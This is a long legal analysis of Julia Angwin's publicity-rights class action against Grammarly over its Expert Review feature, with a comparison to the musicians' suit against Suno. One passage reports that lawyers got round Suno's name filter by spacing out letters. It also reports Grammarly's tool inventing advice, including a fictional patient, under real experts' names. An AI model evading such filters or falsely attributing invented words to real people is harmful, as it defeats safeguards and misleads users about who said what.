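Angwin can point out that *Sondik* comes from an intermediate court, while Judge Koeltl has to predict what New York's highest court would do. Federal judges usually follow intermediate court decisions unless they have a good reason to think the highest court would disagree. The highest court's rule about property gives the same result as *Sondik*.

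Law professor LaFrance makes the best case against that rule in *Choice of Law and the Right of Publicity* (2019). She thinks courts have confused the question of who inherits property with the question of damage to it. An estate needs one set of heirs, so it makes sense to identify them under the law of the dead person's home. But when someone infringes a trademark or invades a person's privacy, courts usually apply the law of the place where it happened or of the state most closely connected with the dispute. She also objects that the rule forces a shopkeeper selling celebrity mugs to work out where each celebrity lives.

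These are good reasons for New York to change its rule, but LaFrance calls it "firmly entrenched." Her alternatives might not help Angwin either. The court in *Sondik* chose New York law using a method close to one she prefers, and if the wrong happened where Expert Review's customers saw the names, it happened all over the country.

Angwin might have had a better chance if she had sued in California. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company used the names and photographs of Hawaii residents in a catalogue. The federal appeals court applied California law because the company distributed the catalogue there and Hawaii had no interest in denying its residents compensation. But New York has chosen its own rules on consent, time limits and other claims, and a California court could well conclude that New York has an interest in applying them to a New Yorker.

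Moving Angwin's case now would probably not help, because when a federal court transfers a lawsuit for convenience, the new court normally applies the choice-of-law rules of the state where the case began, which here is New York. LaFrance reports that a New York federal judge used California's rules in *Rams v. Def Jam Recordings* (2016) because that case had begun in California.

### New York's statute for people who live elsewhere

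Angwin's New York claim has the opposite problem because she brings it for the whole proposed class, including people who have never lived in New York, rather than only for the subclass of New York residents.

The wording of the statute favors Angwin. Section 51 gives a claim to "any person" whose name a company uses "within this state", without mentioning where that person lives. The company doesn't have to be in New York either. Quimbee's summary of *Cuccioli v. Jekyll & Hyde Neue Metropol Bremen Theater Produktion GmbH* describes a German theatre company that put an actor's likeness on a CD and sold copies to New Yorkers through local record shops and its website. The court applied New York's statute to the CD.

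However, the domicile rule also defeated a New York claim in *Cummings v. Soul Train*. Jeremiah Cummings, a musician from Illinois, sued over DVDs of his old television performances. Several of the companies he sued had a place of business in New York, but Judge Schofield dismissed his New York publicity claim because he could use only the law of his home state. The judge then dismissed his Illinois claim because that state's statute exempted the recordings.

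McMahon (2021) was blunter in *Champion v. Moda Operandi, Inc*, a case involving 43 runway models, 26 of whom lived outside New York. She wrote that the state's law provides protection "for New York residents only". That phrase is from her introduction and does not appear in the statute. But she sits in the court where Angwin filed, and she evidently thought the point needed no argument.

A privacy claim may offer a way around the rule. After rejecting Cummings's publicity claim, Schofield considered his privacy claim under Section 50 on its merits, even though Cummings lived in Illinois. That claim failed because his performances were a matter of public interest. LaFrance notes that judges in this court regularly treat publicity claims as disputes about property and privacy claims as disputes about injury, even though both come from the same statute.

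Experts from other states could therefore describe their New York claim as a privacy claim. Angwin's lawyers have left room for this by alleging both an invasion of privacy and a loss of control over the commercial use of people's names. The label seems a weak basis for deciding which state's law applies, and it may not help much, because the court in *Sondik* located the injury in the state where the plaintiff lived.

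### Three named experts

Suppose that Grammarly showed customers in New York City the names of a poet who lives in Queens, a screenwriter who lives in Los Angeles and a historian who lives in a state that forbids the unauthorised use of a name only in advertisements. None of the three consented, and no advertisement included their names. If each could prove the other parts of a claim, they could keep the following:

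| Named expert | Law of the expert's home state | California law for everyone | New York law for names shown there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet in New York | Sections 50 and 51 | Both California claims | Sections 50 and 51 |
| Screenwriter in California | Both California claims | Both California claims | Sections 50 and 51 |
| Historian in the third state | Probably none | Both California claims | Sections 50 and 51 |

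New York's precedents favour the first approach. Angwin's complaint combines the other two, which would let all three people sue under both states' laws.

The poet is in Angwin's position and would probably lose her California and unjust enrichment claims, but she would still have a strong claim under Section 51. The screenwriter could keep his California claims even in a New York court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Bobby Brown's Claims for the Use of His Name and Likeness* (2020), a law firm article, describes how the court where Angwin filed dismissed the singer's California publicity claim over a documentary about Whitney Houston. The order strongly supported documentary makers' free-speech rights, so the court did not reject the claim for relying on another state's law.

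The historian could recover nothing because of where she lives, even though Grammarly used her name in the same way as the others'. A California court might not apply California law to her claim. In *Lightbourne v. Printroom* (2015), a former college football player wanted to represent players from several states whose photographs a California company had sold. The judge declined to apply California law to players who lived elsewhere, because most states by then had some protection of their own and were entitled to set its limits.

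Taken with *Downing*, this means, rather perversely, that the historian might be able to use California's law if her own state had none, but because her state has a weak law, she may have to rely on it. LaFrance does not find the distinction persuasive, because offering no protection may be as much a choice as offering a little.

A person's domicile can be hard to determine. Stephen King has homes in Maine and Florida, so a court might have to decide which state is his domicile before it could decide what rights he has. The answer can depend on where he votes, pays taxes and keeps a bank account. Marilyn Monroe's estate maintained for decades that she had been domiciled in New York, which saved it California taxes. When her heirs later sought California's right of publicity, they argued that she had been domiciled in California, but the courts held them to the estate's earlier position.

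Angwin's lawyers could protect the California claims by adding a plaintiff who lives in California. They could also add plaintiffs from other states and plead each state's law separately, as the plaintiffs in the Spokeo case did with several states. Neither change would give Angwin a California claim, and the historian would still need the court to apply another state's law instead of her own state's.

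## Free speech, published work and the imitation of style

The laws Angwin relies on would forbid much ordinary writing if read literally. A biographer of Stephen King uses his name to sell a book that King may hate. A reviewer of Angwin's book *Dragnet Nation* uses her name, and so did every newspaper that covered her lawsuit. If all these writers needed permission, people could veto any unflattering book or article about themselves. Legislatures and courts have limited the right of publicity for this reason, and also because the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and a free press, overrides state law.

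The US Supreme Court has decided only one case about this conflict. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), a television station filmed a human cannonball's entire 15-second act and showed it on the news. The court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station from the performer's claim. Lower courts can take little from that ruling when someone uses only a name, so they have developed their own tests, which vary from state to state.

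### The main limits

New York courts don't count a newsworthy use as a use for trade, and they consider almost any subject of public interest newsworthy. In *Finger v. Omni Publications International* (1990), a science magazine illustrated an article about caffeine and in vitro fertilisation with a photograph of Joseph and Ida Finger and their six children. The couple had not conceived any of the children through in vitro fertilisation. The Court of Appeals still ruled against the family, because fertility was a matter of public interest and a picture of a large family had a real relationship to it. A publisher loses this protection if the picture has no real relationship to the article, or if the article is an advertisement in disguise.

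New York also excuses incidental uses, meaning those too slight to matter commercially. In *Damron v. Doubleday, Doran & Co.* (1928), a man lost his suit over a novel that mentioned his name once. Judges look at how prominent the name is, how it relates to the subject of the work and whether it would help the work sell.

California's Section 3344 exempts the use of a name in connection with news, public affairs or sports coverage. In *Dora v. Frontline Video* (1993), a well-known surfer objected to a documentary about early surfing at Malibu. A state appeals court held that "public affairs" covers more than news and includes the history of surfing.

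The California Supreme Court added a test for expressive works in *Comedy III v. Saderup*. Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy act, in charcoal and sold the picture on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether he had added enough of his own expression to transform their likenesses into something new, or whether the likenesses were the whole point of the work. It also considered whether the work's value came mainly from the celebrities' fame. Saderup lost because, despite his skill, he had drawn a conventional portrait. The court thought Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might well pass, because Warhol used them to comment on fame.

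### The best speech defence for Expert Review

Mehrotra argued publicly that Grammarly was attributing ideas to their sources. This is narrower than a free speech defence, which he only hinted at when he warned about breaking the internet. Superhuman's lawyers could make a much broader argument.

Grammarly's owner could first argue that writing advice is speech. The First Amendment protects Stephen King's *On Writing* even though he charges for it, and it would protect a magazine column on what people can learn from John Carreyrou's openings. It also protects some software, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games deserve the same protection as books.

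It is less certain that the First Amendment protects text written by a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Superhuman could reply that its employees designed the tool and that its customers have a right to receive the advice, regardless of who or what wrote it.

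The company could point out that many of the named experts are public figures. FindLaw's summary of Angwin's complaint mentions Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, and Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Nobody needs their permission to discuss their work. The methods of successful writers are also a matter of public interest. Journalism schools teach them under the writers' names, and King wrote a book about his.

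Under *Finger*, the connection between a person and a newsworthy subject can be loose. Carreyrou is much more closely connected to vivid scene-setting than the Finger family was to caffeine.

A false impression might not defeat the defence either. In *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000), a magazine for teenagers printed photographs of a 14-year-old model beside a letter from a girl who regretted having sex while drunk. Readers could easily have thought the model had written the letter. The Court of Appeals held that the model had no claim under Sections 50 and 51 if the column was newsworthy and the pictures had a real relationship to it.

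California courts have also protected words invented for real people. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the television network FX over *Feud*, a drama in which her character gave an interview that never took place. A state appeals court dismissed her claims in 2018, holding that the makers of a drama about real people did not need her consent.

Superhuman could use these precedents together to argue that Expert Review is commentary on how well-known authors write, applied to a new text. The argument is serious, and it is strongest when a comment applies something the expert has actually said. If Grammarly had told a user to cut an adverb and cited King's published advice on adverbs, a court might well have treated the comment as a protected reference to his views.

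### Where the defence breaks down

The $12 subscription does not by itself defeat this argument. In *New Kids on the Block v. News America Publishing* (1992), two newspapers had invited readers to vote for their favourite member of a pop group by calling a phone line that cost up to 95 cents a minute. A federal appeals court ruled against the group, holding that the polls fell within California's exemption for news and that the newspapers could make money from them.

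But callers to the poll paid to express an opinion about the group, while the suggestion "Sharpen the opening" was about the customer's draft and contained no information about Angwin.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this difference should matter. In *Freedom of Speech and the Right of Publicity* (2003), Eugene Volokh argued that the right is probably unconstitutional outside commercial advertising. On his view, Angwin would have to show that her name was part of an advertisement, which is the weakest part of her case.

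Rothman, who thinks Angwin has a strong claim, and the constitutional scholar Robert Post offer a more useful approach in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020). They distinguish contributions to public discussion, which deserve the most protection, from advertising and ordinary commodities such as mugs. An Expert Review comment is harder to classify than a mug because it consists of words. But Grammarly showed each comment privately to one customer, and it concerned only one draft, so it contributed very little to public discussion of anyone's work.

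The invented advice is a bigger problem for the company. In *Messenger*, the Court of Appeals distinguished newsworthy articles from the largely fictional accounts in *Binns* and the Spahn biography, which had traded on the men's identities. Superhuman could argue that inventing a few comments is very different from inventing a life story. But Grammarly had nothing to report about Angwin apart from her short biography, and all the advice under her name was invented. The public's interest in how Julie Brill thinks companies should handle personal data does not extend to an edit she never suggested.

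*Feud* is a poor comparison for a similar reason. Its viewers knew they were watching actors perform a script, and the invented interview helped tell a story about de Havilland and her contemporaries. Expert Review told no story, and Grammarly gave its users less help in working out who was speaking.

In *Eastwood*, the appeals court held that California's exemption for news does not protect an article that the publisher knows is false or publishes with reckless disregard for the truth. Superhuman would argue that "inspired by" is too vague to be false, while Angwin would argue that the company knew its software was making up advice on behalf of people who had never given any. If a judge applied the *Eastwood* rule to Expert Review at all, the outcome could depend on what the team believed the model was doing with the experts' work.

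The names were too prominent to count as incidental use, even if each was only one of hundreds. Angwin's name took up almost as much space as the advice, "Sharpen the opening." In *Damron*, by contrast, the man's name was mentioned once in a novel and was not used as a heading.

The transformative use test is harder to apply. Superhuman could argue that nearly all the text was new and that the names were only raw material. But the new text did not transform Angwin's identity, because Grammarly accurately presented her as a distinguished journalist and depicted her doing roughly what such journalists do.

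Angwin's case resembles *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), in which a rock band sued over a video game with realistic animated versions of its members. The game had plenty of original content, but a California appeals court held that the use was not transformative because the characters performed songs, as the band was famous for doing. A comic sketch about Angwin's editing would have a better chance of counting as transformative.

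New York's highest court has not adopted the transformative use test, so it may matter more to the Californian experts than to Angwin. Newsworthiness is the more relevant speech defence to her claim. It would protect many articles about her, and perhaps a tool that accurately explained her reporting methods, but courts would have to extend it considerably to protect the Expert Review comments in her complaint.

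### Removing the names

If Grammarly had shown the same comments under the heading "Suggestions from an AI editor", Angwin would have lost nearly all the basis for her case. Section 51 protects a person's name, portrait, picture, likeness and voice, and Section 3344 has a similar list. Neither list includes a person's way of writing. Her unjust enrichment claim would also have little support.

California's common law is more flexible. In *White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992), Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The federal appeals court held that Vanna White, the show's hostess, could sue even though Samsung had not used her name or face. By that reasoning, Grammarly could not have avoided the claim by replacing "Julia Angwin" with "the investigative journalist who founded The Markup". It could have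 avoided the claim by removing both her name and the biography, because nobody could identify her from the suggestion "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront".

Copyright protects the particular words a writer chooses, but not ideas, methods or a general manner of writing. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a federal judge explained that Picasso could own the copyright in a Cubist painting of three women, but any other artist could still paint three women in a Cubist style. Likewise, anyone may imitate Hemingway by writing short declarative sentences about fishing and war, as entrants in the International Imitation Hemingway Competition did for years.

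There are good reasons not to let writers own a style. Styles overlap, and writers learn them partly from other writers. If Carreyrou owned the practice of opening with a concrete scene, he could sue many other American magazine writers, including some who were doing it before he was. A court would also struggle to decide where his style ended. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended against extending the protection it proposed for people's voices and appearances to artistic style.

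Resemblance in style is not enough to infringe copyright, but an imitation can infringe if it reproduces too much of a particular work. Copying books to train a model raises separate questions, which also depend on what the company copied.

*Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit that visual artists brought against several makers of AI image generators, shows that a company's public use of artists' names can strengthen a claim against it. The artists first objected that users could request pictures in their style by typing their names. Judge Orrick, who also heard the Spokeo case, dismissed their publicity claims in 2023 because they had not shown that the companies used their names to advertise or sell anything. The artists then put more emphasis on a list of over 4,700 artists that the chief executive of Midjourney, one of the companies, had posted to show which styles its software could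 imitate. In 2024, Orrick allowed a false endorsement claim based on that list to proceed. That ruling concerned a trademark claim at an early stage, so it doesn't settle Angwin's case, but a company that displays the names itself is in a weaker position than one whose users supply them.

### Jason Isbell's case against Suno

Jason Isbell and three other musicians are trying to establish that users' prompts can be enough. They filed a proposed class action on 31 August 2026 in federal court in Boston against Suno, which makes software that generates songs from written instructions. Isbell is a singer-songwriter with six Grammy awards. The others are the blues musician Guy Forsyth, the saxophonist Eduardo Calle and David Lowery, who sings in the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker.

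Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that none of the plaintiffs' 17 claims is for copyright infringement. Most rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, including New York's Section 51 and California's common law. In another, the plaintiffs accuse Suno of storing singers' "voiceprints" without the written consent that Illinois requires for biometric data.

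The musicians' lawyers tested Suno by typing in names. Entering "jason isbell" produced a song called "Paper Bell" and a picture of a paper bell in front of a church. Suno described the song as contemporary Americana with fingerpicked acoustic guitar. Entering "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song with his name as its title. Suno rejected some names, but the lawyers could get around its filter by putting spaces between the letters. One song made this way began with a man shouting the name of the salsa singer Hector Lavoe.

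They accuse Suno of using the musicians' identities first by extracting, during training, the characteristics that make each performer recognisable, and then by selling a product in which a name works as a "retrieval key" for those characteristics. The first theory is far more ambitious because, if a court accepted it, Suno could be liable for what is inside the model even if no customer ever typed Isbell's name.

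Isbell's lawyers say he does not claim to own a style such as country, Americana or the blues. They also accept that a streaming service may list musicians by name so that listeners can find their work. They argue that a name used this way points to the musician, whereas in Suno it "points inward to a capability built into Suno's model".

Expert Review did both. A working link to *Bad Blood* under Carreyrou's name directed the user to his book, much as a library catalogue would. The feature also put his name on a comment about chalk dust that Grammarly had generated. Mehrotra's attribution argument fits the link much better than it fits the comment.

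On 3 November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). The company argued that naming an artist is a protected way to describe a sound, and compared a prompt to a producer's request for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It said its software converts artists' names into descriptions instead of passing the names to the model, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock".

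Suno's other main argument was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Suno argued that Congress has chosen not to give anyone rights in a style, and that the states may not create such rights under another name. The musicians had anticipated this in their complaint, writing that a person's identity is not a work of authorship and so falls outside copyright.

Superhuman could also argue that copyright law preempts Angwin's claim. In *In re Jackson* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against the rapper 50 Cent, who had sued another rapper, Rick Ross, for sampling "In Da Club" and using the name 50 Cent in the track's title. The court thought his publicity claim was an attempt to control a copyrighted recording. But Expert Review reproduced no identifiable sentence of Angwin's, and she objects that the words weren't hers, so she is not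 trying to control a work.

Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that the musicians filed an amended complaint on 24 November that added 16 plaintiffs, bringing the total to 20. The new plaintiffs include The Chicks, the highest-profile act to have joined, according to Costa (2026) in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*. Suno had objected that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, and the new plaintiffs come from ten more states, including New York and California.

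The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's request to dismiss the case. Houghton presents this as keeping the lawsuit alive, but he also writes that she did so "in light of the new filing", which sounds procedural. The musicians had since replaced the complaint that Suno wanted dismissed, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new one. Nothing in Houghton's description of the order suggests that Kelley has decided whether the First Amendment protects a name in a prompt.

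The amended complaint also covers version 6 of Suno's software, released in September 2026, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians argue that a record label can license a recording but not the performer's identity, and allege that the new version still responds to their names. A prompt for the late bandleader Willie Colón reportedly produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

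The two lawsuits involve similar laws but rather different facts:

| | Angwin's case | Isbell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduces the name | Grammarly's software | The user, in a prompt |
| What the customer receives | Written advice with the name beside it | A song, a description and a picture, sometimes with the name in the title or lyrics |
| How people would recognise the person | From a full name and biography | Mainly from the sound, if they recognise it at all |
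| Whether training the model is itself a violation | Not one of her main arguments | Yes, according to the musicians |
| The company's response | Public statements that it attributed its sources | A motion arguing that the First Amendment protects naming an artist to describe a style, and that copyright law preempts the claims |

A recognisable sound can be part of a person's identity. After Bette Midler declined to sing in a car advertisement, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court let her sue, but limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Tom Waits later won damages over a similar imitation in an advertisement for crisps.

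Isbell has to extend those cases from advertisements to the output of a product, and sometimes from a voice to a combination of instruments, mood and pictures. Calle plays the saxophone, so there may be no voice to imitate. A song with fingerpicked guitar could sound like Isbell or any of several hundred other people, and Suno's argument gets stronger as the evidence comes closer to describing a genre. The songs that include a musician's name are easier cases and most resemble Angwin's.

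In *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians' Identities*, written before Suno responded, the lawyer Mehta calls the theory "ambitious" because it does not depend on a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording. Houghton, a music industry journalist, is more optimistic and thinks the musicians have found a "potent potential legal vulnerability". Mehta's caution seems more justified until a court rules on the theory.

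Angwin could win even if Isbell loses. If a judge decides that Suno's users may type a name to describe a sound, Superhuman will still have to explain why it displayed names that its users had not typed. A victory for Isbell would matter more to Newton, whose deeper worry was that AI models use his writing without mentioning him. It would suggest that using someone's identity inside a model can count as exploiting it, although a writer would still have to show that readers could recognise that identity in the prose.

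Grammarly could have avoided most of this trouble by handling names the way Suno says its filter does. When the model produced the name "John Carreyrou", Expert Review could have replaced it with "narrative nonfiction with vivid scenes" and shown the user only that description.

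## The proposed class, the harm and the money

If Angwin wins only for herself, Superhuman may owe her a modest sum. The case threatens the company mainly because she wants to sue on behalf of everyone in her position, and nobody outside the company knows how many people that is.

### Who would be in the class

In her complaint, Angwin defines the nationwide class as everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman used for Expert Review, on any of its platforms, without their consent. The period runs to the date of judgment, so it would include any relaunch before then. The subclass is limited to members of that class "who resided in New York State". Angwin doesn't specify when they had to live there, so someone who left the state in 2024 might or might not belong to it.

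People don't have to be famous to belong to the proposed class, but its definition excludes those who live outside the United States, such as a British professor whose name appeared to American customers every day.

Many people in the proposed class probably don't know they are in it. In a newsletter post, *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), Angwin wrote that many people had asked how to find out whether Grammarly had used their names and whether they could join the lawsuit. She said there was no public list of the experts, but she hoped to get one in discovery.

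She also told them that once the judge certified the class, everyone affected would automatically be part of it. ClassAction.org's *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* (2026) also says that people usually don't need to do anything to join a new class action. Membership would be automatic, but only if the judge certifies the class. If the class seeks damages, federal rules also require the court to have its members notified and to let them exclude themselves.

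A class action for damages is an opt-out arrangement, like the one this lawsuit challenges. But class members receive notice before the result binds them, whereas Grammarly used people's names for months without telling them.

### Whether a judge would certify it

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four requirements for every class. The members must be too numerous to sue together as individually named plaintiffs, they must share at least one question of law or fact, the plaintiff's claims must be typical of theirs, and she and her lawyers must be able to represent them fairly. Because Angwin wants damages, she must also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than other ways of resolving the claims.

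The proposed class should easily meet the size requirement. Courts in New York generally presume that 40 members are enough, and Angwin alleges "at least hundreds". The subclass would probably be large enough too, because so many writers live in New York.

Angwin also has a good argument that the class members' claims raise common questions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions separately. Expert Review was one tool from one company, and there is no sign that Superhuman asked any of the experts for consent. A court should reach the same answer for Kara Swisher as for Angwin on whether putting a name on generated advice counts as a use for trade.

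Typicality is harder to show. Stephen King's name appeared on Grammarly's help page, so he may have an advertising claim that Angwin lacks. More seriously, a plaintiff can normally represent other people only on a claim she has herself. If New York law governs Angwin's case, as it probably does, she has no claim under California law to bring for the Californians in the class.

Her lawyer, Peter Romer-Friedman, has previously sued large technology companies over practices she had reported on at ProPublica, and such experience counts in favour of a class's lawyers. The complaint denies that the members have any conflict of interest, but they could have one over money. King would want damages based on what his name is worth, while an assistant professor would do better with equal shares. The judge could address this by creating more subclasses.

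The hardest test is whether common questions outweigh individual ones. The experts live in different states, and their names differ in commercial value and in how often customers saw them. In *Roach v. T.L. Cannon Corp.* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that differences in damages do not by themselves prevent certification. Judge Koeltl could decide whether Superhuman is liable to the whole class and leave the amounts for later. Differences in state law are a bigger obstacle because they affect whether the company is liable at all.

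Angwin argues that a class action is better than separate lawsuits because most people's damages would be too small to cover a lawyer's fees. That is clearly true of an academic whose name appeared twice, but King could afford to sue alone and might prefer to.

The class with the best chance is narrower than either of the two she proposes. It would consist of living New York residents whose names Grammarly showed to users in New York. New York law would govern all their claims, and the company's logs could supply most of the facts.

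### Experts who were also customers

Some of the named experts presumably use Grammarly. Under Superhuman's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, customers agree to settle disputes through individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. They also give up the right to join a class action, although they may still share in a class settlement. The arbitration clause was still there on 29 April 2026, according to *Mandatory Binding Individual Arbitration*, a record on ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms. New users have 30 days to opt out by email.

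An expert who never used Grammarly never agreed to these terms. For experts who did use it, it is unclear whether the clause covers a dispute about their names. It covers claims related to a customer's own "access to or use of the Services", and a novelist's claim over the use of their name does not arise from having once checked a cover letter in Grammarly. But the clause also mentions content displayed through the services and "actions or statements by Superhuman", which, read literally, could cover almost anything the company does.

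Appeals courts disagree about clauses this broad. In 2020, two of them ruled on nearly identical lawsuits against DirecTV over unwanted calls. Both were brought by customers who had signed AT&T phone contracts before AT&T bought DirecTV. In *Mey v. DIRECTV*, the court held that the phone contract covered the dispute, while in *Revitch v. DIRECTV*, the court thought no customer would have expected it to. Neither court covers New York. Superhuman's terms also leave questions about the clause's scope to the arbitrator, so Judge Koeltl might not get to decide whether it covers this case.

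The clause could apply to some of the journalists who investigated the feature. Unless he opted out in time, Newton probably accepted the terms when he signed up for a free trial to look for his own name. Angwin has not said publicly whether she had an account.

Academics with accounts through their universities may be better off. Superhuman excludes its enterprise products from these terms, and its *Customer Business Agreement* (2025) is a contract with the organisation rather than with each user.

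The consumer terms also limit Superhuman's liability to a customer to the fees they paid over the previous 12 months, or $100 if they paid nothing, and rule out exemplary damages. An expert with a free account could argue that the limit covers only liability "under these Terms" and not a claim under a state's publicity law.

Superhuman can use all this to argue that the class raises too many individual questions, such as who had an account, when they opened it and whether they opted out. But Superhuman has the account records. If the clause applies, the judge could exclude those customers or put them in a separate subclass without rejecting the whole class.

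### The dead authors

*Wired*'s first report on Expert Review was about dead professors, whose families probably have nothing to gain from this case. Angwin's New York claim covers only living people, and she has not sued under any statute that protects the dead. The six other experts named in her complaint are all living.

Heirs could try to sue separately under New York's Section 50-f. The current text, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, lets them recover the greater of $2,000 or their actual losses, plus the profits from the use. The dead person must have been domiciled in New York and had a name with commercial value, and the heirs must have registered their claim with the state before the use. In *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect, Part 2*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, Tyler Ochoa points out that the law covers only people who died on or after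 29 May 2021, a limit in the bill but not in the codified statute.

The law does not cover Carl Sagan or bell hooks. Sagan lived in Ithaca, New York, but died about 25 years before the law's cutoff. hooks died in December 2021, after the cutoff, but her home was in Kentucky.

Joan Didion, who died in Manhattan eight days after hooks, meets both conditions. If Grammarly used her name after her heirs had registered, they could claim at least $2,000. A living New York novelist has no guaranteed minimum, which is strange because the law protected living people for more than a century before it covered the dead.

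California also has a statute that covers dead people, Section 3344.1. As it stood in 2000, the California Civil Code (2016) gave heirs a minimum of $750 plus profits. To include any of these families, Angwin would have to add an estate as a plaintiff and sue under the relevant statutes, which would make the class harder to certify.

### What a novelist and an academic could prove

The injuries Angwin alleges are chiefly lost control, false association and lost payment. They could be worth very different amounts to Stephen King and, say, a historian at a small college whose name came up for a few essays.

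Both of them can easily show that they lost control of their names, because the names were used without their consent. That loss is harder to value in money. New York allows compensation for hurt feelings, so each could testify about how they felt when they found out. King would not have to show that he would ever have sold Grammarly his name. In *Grant v. Esquire* (1973), a magazine put Cary Grant's head on a model's body in a fashion feature. Grant did not sell his image for such purposes, but a federal judge in New York held that, if he won, he could recover its fair market value as well as compensation for his feelings.

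King would have much better evidence of lost payment than the historian, who has probably never been paid for the use of her name. Publishers have paid for King's name for decades, and an expert witness could estimate what a software company would have had to offer for it.

There are signs of a market for academics, though. Times Higher Education reports that John Kaag, a philosophy professor, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts about Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot made by Rebind, which contracts scholars for their commentary. GPTZero offered Wes Fenlon $2,000 to help create its template of a game reviewer. Both companies wanted the person's work as well as the name, so the historian's name alone would presumably be worth less.

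The historian can also argue that her name has value to a small audience. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), ordinary users sued because Facebook had shown their names and pictures to their friends in advertisements. Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case, accepting that a friend's endorsement could be worth money to an advertiser even if nobody else had heard of that friend. A student of canal history might likewise take the historian's advice seriously, and Grammarly's software evidently selected her name as a match for that student's essay.

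The historian may even have a stronger claim than King about false association, because an undergraduate might think that a professor had agreed to take part in the feature, while few people would believe that King had read their work. Times Higher Education reports that many universities subscribe to Grammarly and direct students to it. To prove damage to her reputation, however, she would need to find someone who saw a comment under her name and thought less of her. She may never find such a person if only a handful of students saw one.

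In her newsletter, Angwin describes a more damaging example than any in her complaint. Grammarly put her name on a suggestion for an article about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. It proposed replacing the first sentence with an anecdote about "Laura, a patient searching for relief from a chronic condition". Laura did not exist, but the user could insert the anecdote into the article by clicking a button.

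Inventing a patient for a news story can end a journalist's career, so anyone who thought Angwin had recommended it would have good reason to think less of her. The complaint uses a milder example, a user who gets a bad grade. But the Laura suggestion apparently came from a friend's test of the feature, so it shows how Grammarly could harm Angwin's reputation, but not that any ordinary customer saw the suggestion.

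### The $5 million figure

The $5 million in headlines such as remio's *Grammarly Shuts Down Expert Review Feature Following $5 Million Grammarly AI Lawsuit* is a threshold for federal court jurisdiction, not a demand for money. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, the class members' combined claims must exceed that amount, excluding interest and costs.

The complaint refers to the "amount in controversy", which can include the value of a court order as well as damages. A judge will usually accept a plaintiff's figure for this amount unless it is legally certain that she could not recover that much, so the figure is a poor guide to what Superhuman might pay.

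Angwin also says the court can hear the case because the dispute exceeds $75,000, the threshold for an ordinary federal lawsuit between citizens of different states. If her own claim is worth more than that, she could stay in federal court even if the class claims fall short of $5 million.

### What each state's law would pay

The experts' remedies depend heavily on whether they can use California law. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code lets a person recover the company's profits as well as their own losses, while New York's Section 51 allows only compensation for the person's injury and possible exemplary damages. The Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* explains that California reserves punitive damages for oppression, fraud or malice, a stricter standard than New York's.

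| Remedy | New York, Section 51 | California, Section 3344 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Whatever injury the person proves | Actual damages or $750, whichever is greater |
| The company's profits | No provision | Profits attributable to the use that the damages do not already cover |
| Damages to punish the company | At the jury's discretion, for knowing use | For oppression, fraud or malice |
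| Lawyers' fees | No provision | The losing side pays |
| Court order to stop | Available | Available |

The $750 minimum is most useful to people like the historian, who may be unable to prove any financial loss. It applies once per person, regardless of the number of comments. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company that authenticates collectibles put a man's name on 14,060 certificates without his permission. He sought $750 for each, or about $10.5 million, but a California appeals court held that he could recover the $750 only once.

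Angwin's lawyers never mention the figure. Their quotation from Section 3344 stops one sentence before it, though their request for "statutory damages" at the end of the complaint would cover it. They also quote New York's rule on exemplary damages without expressly asking for any. These omissions need not reduce her award, because a federal court can grant a winning plaintiff whatever the law entitles her to, even if she did not request it.

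The strongest evidence for exemplary damages in New York may come from the feature's last days, when Superhuman offered an opt-out but kept the feature running even though it knew some of the names in it. A jury might want to punish that, or it might think two days was a fairly quick response to Newton's article.

The rule on lawyers' fees could help or hurt Angwin. FindLaw's *Court Delivers Bitter Result to Coffee Company in Right of Publicity Case* quotes the statute as awarding fees to the "prevailing party", so she might have to pay Superhuman's fees if she loses. If she loses her Section 3344 claim because New York law applies, she could at least argue that California's fee rule doesn't apply either.

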